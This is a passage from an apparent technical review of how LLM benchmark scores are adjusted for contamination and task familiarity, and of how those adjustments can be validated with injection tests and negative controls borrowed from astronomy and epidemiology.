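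Better training text is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The paper does not explicitly discuss data quality, but two of its results suggest that better text explains little of the newer models' lead. The estimate of ψ, which would include the effect of better text, is close to zero, and the lead almost disappears in completion tests. I think these results together are convincing for MMLU, because a modest set of questions from other benchmarks is unlikely to have taught the older models all the facts they lacked.

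The case is weaker for GSM8K. It has no answer options to remove, so there is no completion result to support the estimate. A model fine-tuned on 600,000 mathematics problems may also learn mathematics as well as the form of the test. If the newer models had learned to reason better from better text, the older ones could have learned the same thing from fine-tuning, and the estimate of ψ would still be near zero. Later studies of equal training examine this problem.

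Results on harder benchmarks were mixed. The lead fell from 0.014 to 0.002 on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, and from 0.015 to zero on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. But it fell only from 0.036 to 0.024 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.016 to 0.013 on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and both remaining leads were statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that their practice data did not match these tests well enough, since most of their practice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 0.049 to 0.016 and was no longer significant. They had no similar check for MATH, where the remaining lead could be real progress or practice that the adjustment missed.

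### How much progress was left

Practice also changes what the results imply about emergence, the pattern in which models do no better than guessing up to a certain scale and then improve quickly. On MMLU, the older models started to beat guessing at about 10²² operations, the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After practice on 64,000 examples, they started at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. A straight line in log C explained 63 per cent of the variation in accuracy before practice and 95 per cent after it. Much of the apparent jump thus came from models learning, at a certain scale, to handle multiple-choice questions without practice. The jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a smoother measure than accuracy, although some researchers had attributed such jumps to accuracy being all-or-nothing.

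To measure progress, the researchers plotted the best accuracy achieved at each level of computation and calculated how much the models released after November 2023 had raised that curve. Measured as an area, the improvement shrank from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU after the adjustment, and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. The adjustment also changed models' rankings on MMLU by 4.8 places on average and by 16 at most. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models looked far better than the Pythia models, which scored no better than guessing, but afterwards the two families followed much the same trend.

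These figures measure accuracy per unit of training computation, which is only one kind of progress. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of training computation, and it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters. A repeat of the study with current models would also lack a good comparison group, since it would be hard to find recent models that had not been trained on test-like tasks.

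### Predicting a score from other questions

Fine-tuning every model on the same practice questions does not remove the effect of leaked answers. A model that learned the answers to 100 test questions in its initial training will probably still know many of them afterward. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) estimates the effect of such leaks by predicting a model's score from its score on a second, reference benchmark.

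Other benchmarks make poor siblings for half-sibling regression because they share the capability that the evaluator wants to keep. ConStat turns this overlap to advantage. The shared capability makes the prediction a good guide to what the model should score, and the residual is the suspected inflation:

δ = S − H(S_ref)

S is the model's score on the original benchmark, and S_ref is its score on the reference benchmark. The function H uses a group of reference models to convert reference scores to the original benchmark's scale. If a reference score of 60 would place a model fifth in this group, H returns the group's fifth-best score on the original benchmark. A smooth curve fills in the values between models. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60 per cent on the reference benchmark, which H converts to a predicted score of 37 on the original. The model actually scored 72, so the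 estimated inflation is 35 points and the corrected score is 37.

What δ measures depends on the reference. Dekoninck and colleagues use three kinds of reference: paraphrases of the original questions, new questions that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in the same style, and different benchmarks for the same skill. To test the method, they deliberately contaminated models with half of each benchmark and took the difference in accuracy between the two halves as the true inflation. The table shows results for four of these models on GSM8K.

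| Model and leaked material | True inflation | Estimate from paraphrases | Estimate from new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original questions | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, paraphrased questions | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Phi-2, original questions | 36.0 | 15.0 | 41.5 |
| Phi-2, paraphrased questions | 20.0 | −4.1 | 22.3 |

The estimates from the new questions were close to the true inflation, though slightly high, and accounted for 94 per cent of its variation across all the contaminated models. Paraphrases revealed at most about half of the inflation when the original questions had leaked, and none when paraphrases had leaked.

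Using a different benchmark as the reference is riskier. Using MathQA to predict GSM8K scores, ConStat estimated that Phi-2's score of 58.9 was inflated by 39.5 points. But models could write out their reasoning on GSM8K, whereas on MathQA they had to pick an option immediately. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this is why Phi-2, a small model whose training concentrated on reasoning, did badly on MathQA. They still call the result "benchmark-specific contamination", because they define contamination as performance that does not generalise, whatever the cause. An evaluator who subtracted the 39.5 points would be removing credit for a real ability to solve problems step by step.

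### When the reference models have seen the answers

ConStat measures inflation relative to the reference models. If leaked questions added 10 points to every reference model's score and 15 to the score of the model under test, the estimate is 5, and the corrected score is still 10 points too high. Dekoninck and colleagues accept this limit but argue that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. That is true if the shared inflation is equal for all models. If the more capable reference models are also more contaminated, H will predict too high a score for any capable model, and the estimate will miss part of that model's inflation.

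They looked for contaminated reference models by testing each one against the others. They removed Mistral 7B from the group because its GSM8K score appeared to be inflated by 8.3 points. They kept Llama 3 70B, despite an estimated inflation of 7.6 points on ARC, because including a contaminated model makes the test less likely to wrongly flag a clean one. This search can find only models that differ from the rest, so it would miss the contamination if all 20 reference models had memorised the same questions to the same degree.

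More recent methods have the same problem. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs of contamination in a model's internal activity, acknowledges that its adjusted score needs an uncontaminated reference panel. The method therefore has to assume that the panel is free of contamination, which is the same kind of assumption it is meant to test.

Release dates can show that a model is clean, since it cannot have trained on a benchmark that did not yet exist. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to estimate the effect of contamination this way but found too few clean models comparable to contaminated ones. In a set of 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be certainly clean. A larger set of 69 models had a few, but they were so weak that no contaminated models had similar ability.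 The estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K was then +1.72 or −0.78, depending only on how the analysts weighted the questions.

### What paraphrases miss

Xiao and Cheng therefore compared each model with itself, using results that Dekoninck and colleagues had released. They subtracted the model's accuracy on paraphrased questions from its accuracy on the originals. They also subtracted the same difference for a clean base model, because paraphrases may be harder for every model. On HellaSwag, for example, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

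Leaking test questions into training had an average effect of 18.7 points. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's legitimate training questions had an effect close to zero (−1.2 points), though only two models were fine-tuned this way. The contrast therefore seems to detect leaked answers but not practice, so it cannot correct scores for practice.

Among 47 public models, rankings on the original questions and on paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises scores but changes the ranking little. This supports the leaderboard's overall order, but is less helpful for choosing between two neighbouring models. The models range from very weak to strong, which keeps the correlation high even if models with similar scores swap places. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, the most extreme case, had an estimated advantage of 16.4 points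 on GSM8K.

A bigger problem is that a model which has memorised a question may also do better on its paraphrase. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) measured this by leaking GSM8K questions into the training of four models, with four training runs each. Compared with questions that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings would therefore reveal only about 6 points of inflation. Opoku and Banahene estimate that such a comparison misses 76 per cent of the effect, with an interval from 50 to 113 per cent. They also cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, which tested twenty ways of updating a benchmark. None that kept the meaning of the questions made scores significantly more resistant to contamination across all the benchmarks.

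Xiao and Cheng's two rankings could thus agree closely partly because both contain most of the same inflation. Their comparison with newly generated questions is a better test, and the correlation there was still 0.972. Their conclusion about rankings therefore probably holds for these models, although the paraphrases alone would not have justified it.

Opoku and Banahene avoid the need for clean reference models by writing questions that have never been public. Any difference between the first wording and later wordings of these control questions must come from the rewriting, not from memory. They then allow for the possibility that rewriting affects the public benchmark slightly differently. If the gap on the public benchmark lies between L and U, the gap on the control questions lies between l and u, and the two rewriting effects differ by at most ρ, then the advantage from exposure to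 the public wording lies between

L − u − ρ and U − l + ρ

If the public gap is between 4 and 10 points, the control gap is between −1 and 2, and ρ is 2, then the advantage is between 0 and 13 points. Subtracting a single figure, such as the difference between the midpoints, would hide how wide that range is. Opoku and Banahene examined five open models on GSM8K and ARC and found no sign of an advantage from the public wording. But the upper limit on the advantage was about 5 points or less in only four of the ten cases, and it does not cover any advantage that carries over to paraphrases.

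*LeakScale* (2026) extends the experimental approach by controlling which benchmark material a model sees and estimating how that exposure changed its score. The cause of the change is therefore certain for the models in the experiment, but an evaluator still has to guess how much benchmark material a commercial model saw.

New questions are a better remedy for leaked answers than any of these estimates, because a model cannot have memorised them. GSM1k is a set of new problems written to imitate GSM8K. Some model families were up to 8 per cent less accurate on it than on GSM8K, while others scored about the same on both. But as Opoku and Banahene point out, a model can still benefit from training on many problems of the same kind, and that practice helps as much on GSM1k as on GSM8K. To remove both advantages, an evaluator would have to give every model the same practice and then test them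 all on new questions.

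## Does giving every model the same training reveal capability or change it?

Giving every model the same training closed the gap between newer and older models on MMLU and GSM8K, but it is unclear whether this removed differences in task familiarity or taught the weaker models some of the skill the test is supposed to measure. Zhang and colleagues investigated this by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models, since the rankings often disagree. If they disagree because the models were trained for different tests, then giving all the models the same training before each test, a procedure they call train-before-test, should make the rankings more alike.

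### Half as many disagreements

The researchers used 61 open models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a separate copy of every model on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training questions, then gave it the test. They tried three learning rates for each copy and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

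They measured the agreement between two rankings by Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (C − D)/(C + D)

C is the number of pairs of models that both benchmarks put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if the benchmarks disagree on half the pairs, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. The average τ over all 276 pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and τ improved for 274 of them. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so two typical benchmarks disagreed on about 440 pairs of models before the training and 220 after it.

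Agreement rose much more for some benchmarks than for others. NQ-Open asks factual questions without giving answer options, and its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Agreement between the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Chance differences between similar models explain little of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues counted models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, agreement still rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

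But the improvement depends heavily on which models one compares.

| Models compared | τ without training | τ after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Under 1 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Pythia family | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Yi family | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The eight Pythia models differ in training computation by a factor of 171, while the seven Yi models differ by a factor of less than 2. After equal training, the Pythia models fell into a clear order, but the Yi models hardly did. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still ranked 36 per cent of pairs in opposite orders. The method would therefore help someone choosing between models that fit on the same computer much less than the figure of 0.76 suggests.

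### What is the single factor?

Zhang and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the table of scores. Giving every model the same training raised the first component's share of the variance from 70 to 86 per cent and lowered the second's from 13 to 7. They conclude that one factor dominates model potential, and that the smaller components in ordinary scores may come from some models having had more exposure to the test tasks than others. Other researchers had interpreted those components as separate abilities, such as reasoning or coding.

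The drop in the second component supports this reading, but the factor that remains may largely reflect scale. It rises with the computation used in a model's initial training, and in the Yi family, where computation hardly varies, the factor explains only 67 per cent of the variance. Zhang's *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* leaves open what the factor is, but suggests that data quality, design and optimisation contribute to it as well as scale.

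The 24 scores in each row of the table come from 24 copies of the same model, each trained for one test. The factor therefore measures how well a model can specialise, not how well any single copy does across all the tests. A copy trained for medical questions may have become worse at arithmetic.

### Could fine-tuning have created the agreement?

Models may differ in how easily they adapt to fine-tuning. If some adapt well to any task, their scores would rise on every benchmark, and rankings across benchmarks would agree for a reason that has little to do with what the models could do before fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) links the amount of text in a model's initial training to how well it adapts later, which gives some reason to worry about this.

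Zhang and colleagues answer this question using perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next in ordinary text. They measured it on encyclopaedia articles, questions from an online forum and abstracts of research papers, all from 2025. Every model in the study came out earlier, so none could have seen these texts in training.

For base models, the ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. Fine-tuning cannot have affected the earlier perplexity measurements, so this agreement is good evidence that the later rankings reflect differences that already existed between the models. It is weaker evidence that those differences are in capability apart from size, because larger models both predict text better and score higher after fine-tuning.

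For instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, τ was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Their explanation is plausible, but the argument is still weakest for the kind of model most people use.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with models of equal size. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, they made 50 variants of a model with 1 billion parameters by changing its training objective and its mixture of text, then fine-tuned them. Perplexity correctly predicted which of two variants would do better in only 33 to 38 per cent of pairs, which is worse than chance. This is an unusually hard test, since some of the variants had learned to fill in missing passages instead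 of predicting the next word, and ordinary perplexity probably undervalues those. Still, the result suggests that the 0.78 depends a good deal on comparing small models with large ones.

### The benchmarks they left out

Zhang and colleagues began with 37 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training questions. They dropped seven that required models to write out answers, which takes a lot of computing and is too hard for the smallest models. They dropped six more because of anomalies.

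Five of these six were excluded because more than a fifth of the models did not improve after fine-tuning. This criterion is questionable because it selects the benchmarks on which the method works. Most of the models that failed to improve had fewer than 500 million parameters and may have been guessing both before and after fine-tuning, in which case their ranking would be mostly noise. Adding the five benchmarks back would create 130 new benchmark pairs. If these pairs had an average τ of 0.52 after training, no better than the average for the retained benchmarks before training, the overall average would be 0.68 instead of 0.76. The exclusions may therefore exaggerate the improvement, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

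The sixth, PAWS-EN, had a negative τ with 23 of 24 other benchmarks before any fine-tuning, meaning it ranked more than half the pairs of models in the opposite order from each of those 23. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an unusual prompt. Leaving out PAWS-EN raised the starting figure, which probably made the improvement look smaller.

### Practice without an answer key

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and where evaluators can choose between several sources of practice material, the choice affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked solutions. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, differed by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Some of this difference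 might cancel out if every model had the same material, but the experiment used only one model, so we can't tell how much.

Their alternative, test-time reinforcement learning alignment, normally needs just one question with a known answer. Reinforcement learning changes a model by rewarding some of its outputs, so that it produces similar ones more often. In each of the first stage's 100 rounds, the model answers the labelled question 32 times, and the training rewards the correct attempts. This is meant to get the model used to the form of the test, such as reasoning before it answers and putting the final answer in a box.

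The second stage trains the model on the test questions without their correct answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and the most common final answer is provisionally treated as correct. Suppose the answer is 12 in 14 attempts, 15 in 10 attempts, and different in each of the other 8. The training rewards the 14 attempts that gave 12, whether or not 12 is right. This majority-vote reward comes from *TTRL* (2025). After 300 training steps with four questions each, Wang and Heckel test the model on the same questions.

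The two stages depend on each other, because a majority vote rewards agreement rather than correctness. On a medical benchmark with four possible diagnoses, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93 per cent of the time. Its answers almost always agreed, but it scored 25 per cent, the same as guessing. For a similar reason, Wang and Heckel do not recommend the method for writing code, where agreement between attempts does not reliably show whether a program works.

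The method raised the correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. For one small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while supervised fine-tuning on a large set of mathematics problems took 32 times as long. Changing the labelled question moved accuracy on MATH500 by less than 1 point. This suggests that the choice of question matters little, although swapping one question for another is a much smaller change than swapping one training set for another.

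To check whether training on the test questions without the answers amounts to cheating, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Scores on the unseen half were only slightly lower, so the models had not simply memorised an answer to each question. But both halves contain the same kind of problem, so the comparison cannot distinguish a model that had become better at mathematics from one that had only learned the form of the test.

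### A 27-point lead that almost vanished

Wang and Heckel then used the method to examine reasoning models. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. In previously published results, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel aligned all the models, the lead almost vanished, and the base model did better than several of the fine-tuned ones.

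The before and after figures come from different tests, so the comparison is less reliable than it looks. The scores behind the 27-point lead came from earlier papers. Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves and cut off answers at 3,072 tokens, which could hurt models that reason at length. Their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model give some idea of how much this matters.

| Accuracy on MATH500 | Published score | After alignment |
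|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuned version | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Lead | 49.4 | 5.8 |

The fine-tuned version lost nearly 4 points, perhaps because of the new test conditions or because the training had rewarded some wrong answers. But most of the lead disappeared because the base model gained 40 points. A model that reaches 40 per cent after seeing one correct answer was almost certainly better at mathematics than its original score of 0.6 per cent suggested.

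One group of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, stayed ahead of the base model after alignment, so the method does not make all models look equal. These models had learned from the output of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that such training can improve reasoning beyond what familiarity with the task provides.

Wang and Heckel found large gains in medicine too. In this benchmark, the model has to choose one of four diagnoses from a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scans. Here the first stage used four labelled cases, one for each diagnosis. Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9 to 42.3 per cent, and MedGemma-3-4B, a model adapted for medicine, rose from 69.4 to 86 per cent. Two Qwen3 models did about as well as human doctors. However, the models had all the relevant information in a single prompt. Wang and Heckel did not test the harder version of the benchmark, in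 which the model has to decide which examinations to request.

### Familiarity, teaching or a ceiling

These results allow at least three explanations, which make different predictions.

| What equal training mainly does | How scores should rise | What should happen to differences between models |
|---|---|---|
| Removes unfamiliarity | Quickly, after very few examples, and most where the format is new to the model | Differences in ability remain |
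| Teaches the skill | More slowly, depending on how much the material teaches | Weaker models catch up if they have more to learn |
| Pushes models towards a common ceiling | Until the models reach a similar level | Strong models become hard to tell apart, and their order becomes less reliable |

In many cases, the speed of the gains supports the view that training reveals existing capability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains how a single example can help so much. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows the model which kind of answer the test requires, so it can improve without learning any arithmetic.

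They also propose a way to tell revealing a skill from teaching it, by measuring how much useful information a model takes in during training:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of ℓᵢ − L over the training examples, where ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i just before it learns from that example, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples, both in bits. Suppose the errors on four examples are 3, 1.5, 0.7 and 0.6 bits, and the finished model averages 0.5. The model has absorbed 2.5 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.8 bits. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

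Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and Heckel report this measure, which would help to separate the first two explanations. Without it, teaching remains a real possibility for supervised fine-tuning. Five passes through as many as 50,000 questions is far more than a model should need to learn a format. All four collections of worked solutions gave the model practice at solving mathematics problems, so the 16-point difference between collections also suggests that their content or style matters. And if DeepSeek-R1-Distill learned to reason better from a stronger model's solutions, an evaluator who fine-tunes every model on such solutions may be teaching those models to reason too.

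Wang and Heckel's method is less likely to teach the model something new, because it gives the model almost no correct answers from outside. The model can still get better at choosing between approaches it can already use, which some people would call learning.

Zhang and colleagues' results do not fit well with the idea that training pushed the models to nearly the same level. If it had, small random differences would have determined the models' order, and the benchmarks would have agreed on that order less than before, but they agreed more. However, this argument mostly concerns models of very different sizes, whereas Wang and Heckel compared each base model with fine-tuned versions of the same size.

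Majority-vote training also has its own ceiling, set by the answers a model already gives most often. In an idealised case with three questions, the correct answer is the most common one for both models on the first two, but both usually give the same wrong answer on the third.

| Chance of a correct answer | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 45 | 15 | 40 |
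| Fine-tuned model | 95 | 90 | 15 | 67 |
| Either model after majority-vote training | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 |

The fine-tuned model starts 27 points ahead but scores the same as the base model after both get the same training, because its whole advantage was giving the right answer more consistently. Wang and Heckel attribute such advantages largely to task familiarity. But a model can be inconsistent even when it is fully familiar with the format, and a user who asks each question once would get noticeably better answers from the fine-tuned model. An evaluator could test for this before any training by taking a majority vote over each model's repeated answers to each question. If the base model's votes are already as accurate as the fine-tuned model's, the difference is mostly one of consistency.

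Real training is more complicated than this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small mathematics model that sometimes later solved problems its original majority answer had got wrong. On other problems it got worse, which the paper attributes to repeated rewards for a wrong majority answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Majority Voting* (2026) finds that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer is in the majority. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common answer is sometimes wrong, especially on complex reasoning problems.

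Majority-vote training could hide real differences on hard questions. Suppose a fine-tuned model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, while the base model never solves it. The training would push the fine-tuned model's success rate towards zero too, removing an advantage that had nothing to do with format.

Familiarity seems the best explanation for the most dramatic gains, such as the Llama model's rise from 0.6 per cent. It is less convincing for the whole 27-point lead, part of which may have come from greater consistency. For supervised fine-tuning on large training sets, the published results cannot separate the effects of familiarity from those of teaching.

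### Potential and released performance

Under any of these explanations, the score after equal training belongs to a model that the developer did not release. A hospital that installs MedGemma as released should expect a score closer to 69 per cent than 86 on those diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues accept that potential differs from released performance, and recommend their method as a complement to ordinary testing. They see it as most useful to people choosing a model to adapt, or developers deciding which version of an unfinished model to continue training.

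Potential also matters for safety. Donoway and colleagues point out that if a model already has a hidden ability, people with few resources may be able to bring it out with little data. So if anyone can download and fine-tune a model, a low score on a test of dangerous skills is not very reassuring unless the evaluators have also tried training the model.

As with the original adjustment, outsiders can rarely apply either method to the most capable commercial models, because both methods change a model's parameters. Even where companies sell fine-tuning, an outsider may not be able to ensure that two companies' models receive the same training. Zhang and colleagues blame companies that make fine-tuning difficult, not the method. Their evidence comes from models of at most 14 billion parameters, and it may not hold for much larger ones with extensive post-training.

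The nearest substitute for fine-tuning is to put worked examples in the prompt. Evaluators can do this with almost any closed model because it needs no access to the parameters. With five examples, the average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. However, this method does not show how much further a model would improve with training, which usually only the company that made the model can find out.

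## How can we tell whether an adjustment has worked?

Equal training and length control both made rankings agree more closely, but this is limited evidence that they worked, because rankings can share an error. A useful check must be able to fail when the correction is wrong. The most obvious check is whether the adjusted scores still correlate with the nuisance, but linear regression guarantees that they don't. In the earlier example, where capability Q and familiarity N had a correlation of 0.6, the residual Q − 0.6N has no correlation with N. True capability does correlate with N, so a perfect correction would do worse on this check than the flawed one.

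### Adding a planet to real data

Astronomers test their corrections by injection and recovery. They add an artificial signal of known size to real data, run the correction, and measure how much of the signal survives. Foreman-Mackey, Montet and colleagues used this test in *A systematic search for transiting planets in the K2 data* (2015), with data from the Kepler telescope's K2 mission. They extracted 150 patterns of variation that the stars shared. Subtracting these patterns from one star's brightness reduced the noise from 264 parts per million to 31. They then injected an artificial transit into the same star's data and compared three corrections.

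| Correction | Telescope errors | Injected transit |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 10 patterns | Many remain | Depth roughly right |
| Subtract 150 patterns | Mostly gone | Distorted and too shallow |
| Fit 150 patterns and a transit together | Mostly gone | Depth right |

The third correction is a joint fit, which estimates the signal and the errors at the same time:

brightness(t) = Σₖ wₖpₖ(t) − Z·b(t) + noise

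Each p is a shared pattern, and each w is its weight. The function b(t) equals 1 during the supposed transit and 0 otherwise, and Z is the transit's depth. If the model leaves out the transit term, the patterns absorb part of the dip.

The size of the loss depends on how closely the patterns can be combined to resemble a transit. If together they reproduce a share R² of the variation in b(t), subtracting them first leaves a depth of (1 − R²)Z. With an R² of 0.3, a transit 100 parts per million deep would appear to be 70 deep. The joint fit gives 100 on average, but its standard error is about 20 per cent larger (a factor of 1/√0.7) because the data contain less information that distinguishes the planet's signal from the telescope's errors. *Stellar and Planetary Properties of K2 Campaign 1 Candidates* (2015) points out that anyone who removes the errors first implicitly assumes that the removal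 is perfect and leaves the signal intact.

*Periodic transit and variability search with simultaneous systematics filtering* (2015) tested planet searches with injected signals and found that fitting only the errors was preferable to a joint fit, although for transits the difference was only a few per cent. A joint fit's extra freedom may let it match noise as well as signal. Once the search has found a signal, the paper still recommends a joint fit to restore the signal's proper size. Evaluators are usually at this later stage, since they know which models they are comparing and want to measure the difference.

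Foreman-Mackey and colleagues also ran five injections for each of 21,703 stars. They counted a planet as recovered if the search got its period and the time of its transit right to within 6 hours. Even for the brightest stars, they recovered fewer than 90 per cent of the planets, because some of those injected were small and had long orbits. A recovery rate therefore depends on the mix of signals injected, and an evaluator who injects only large improvements will get a misleadingly high rate.

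The injection tests measured how many planets the search missed, but not how many false ones it found. The real search produced 741 signals. Foreman-Mackey and colleagues discarded most of them by eye, a step they left out of the tests, and ended with 36 candidates. *Stellar and Planetary Properties of K2 Campaign 1 Candidates* used other evidence, including sharper images of the stars, to confirm 21 of them as planets.

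### What should an evaluator inject?

The easiest injection is to add 10 points to one model's score in the results table and repeat the regression, but this can make a bad correction look perfect. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the regression predicts a score of 1.6N. With many models in the data, changing one score hardly affects that coefficient, so nearly all of the 10 points remain after the adjustment.

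| Injection | Change in raw score | Change in prediction | Change in adjusted score | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points of capability | +10 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 10 points of familiarity | +10 | +16 | −6 | 0 |
| 10 points of each | +20 | +16 | +4 | +10 |

The adjustment passes the test in the first row because the injected signal added capability but no familiarity. Real training tends to add both, as in the last row, where the adjustment keeps only 4 of the 10 points. The injected signal must therefore change the nuisance variable as real training would.

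Injecting familiarity alone would also have exposed the fault, since the adjusted score should not have changed. An evaluator can inject a nuisance effect in this way by fine-tuning some models on test-like tasks, or by asking a chatbot for longer answers. But a correction that gave every model the same score would pass such a test, so the evaluator has to inject capability as well.

Astronomers know the size of their artificial planet, but an evaluator who trains a model further has to measure how much capability the training added, without relying on the score being tested. One way would be to invent a country and train a copy of an open model on articles about it. A second copy could get the same articles plus practice on multiple-choice questions about other subjects, as a developer might provide. The evaluator would measure what each copy had learned by asking open questions and marking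 the answers by hand, then check how much of that gain remained in the adjusted multiple-choice score. This would test the adjustment only for factual knowledge. Adding a known amount of reasoning ability is much harder, and a short period of extra training may not affect familiarity in the same proportion as a full training run.

### Tests that capability should not affect

Epidemiologists use negative controls to look for bias that remains after an adjustment. A negative control outcome is one that the suspected bias can affect but the cause of interest cannot. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of older people in which those who had a flu vaccine were less likely to go to hospital during the flu season. The researchers found virtually the same association before the season, when there was little flu for the vaccine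 to prevent, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, give two conditions for a control used to detect bias. The cause of interest must have no effect on it, and it must be subject to the same bias as the outcome of interest. For AI models, such a control is a test whose scores depend on the nuisance but not on the capability. Suppose an evaluator has adjusted scores on a four-option science test for familiarity with the format, and newer models still lead older ones by 5 points. A suitable control could use the same layout but ask which of four options is the word "river". Any model that can read should know the answer, so score differences would mostly reflect how well the models handle the format.

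If the newer models also lead by 4 points on the control after the same adjustment, most of their remaining lead in science could come from familiarity with the format. If they are level on the control, format is a less likely explanation. Leaked science answers could still explain the lead, because they would not help a model find the word "river". If every model scores 100 per cent on the control, it may be too easy to show a difference in familiarity that matters on harder questions.

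*Negative controls* warns that a control can show a difference because of measurement error or how the researchers selected their cases, even if the bias they were looking for is absent. A control can also show no difference because two biases cancel. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding before the analysis what will count as a null result and how closely the control's biases must match those of the main outcome.

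With many controls, researchers can estimate how large the leftover bias usually is. Bots and colleagues describe a method that fits a normal distribution to the controls' results and compares the main result with that distribution instead of with zero. Its first two applications used 37 and 67 controls. Suppose that newer models lead by an average of 2 points on 40 control tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 after allowing for sampling error, and by 4 points in science, with a standard error of 1. The science lead has a p-value below 0.0001 when compared with zero. But it is only 2 points above the average bias in the controls, and the standard deviation for that comparison is √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.8, so the p-value rises to about 0.27. This calculation assumes that the bias in the science test comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls.

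Negative controls do not detect a correction that removes too much of the real signal, as half-sibling regression did in the moth survey. Injections complement these controls because they can show how much of that signal was lost.

### When the covariate is a poor measure

An evaluator may adjust for the right nuisance and still leave much of it in the scores because the covariate measures it badly. In the astronomers' error formula, a noisy sibling measurement leaves noise in the estimate of a signal. In a regression with several variables, a noisy covariate can also make another variable appear to have an effect it does not have.

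*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools over 120 summer days. Hot weather increases both, so they correlate at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. But if the researcher has only people's ratings of how hot the day felt, the adjusted correlation is 0.33 and statistically significant, wrongly suggesting that ice cream sales and deaths are related even after accounting for heat. Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times and got a false finding like this in 92 per cent of cases.

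The heat ratings had a reliability of 0.4, so 40 per cent of their variance reflected the actual temperature. Westfall and Yarkoni say this is fairly typical of a single survey question in psychology. They also calculated how often researchers would find a significant effect after adjustment when the covariate explained the whole association. The usual target for this false-positive rate is 5 per cent.

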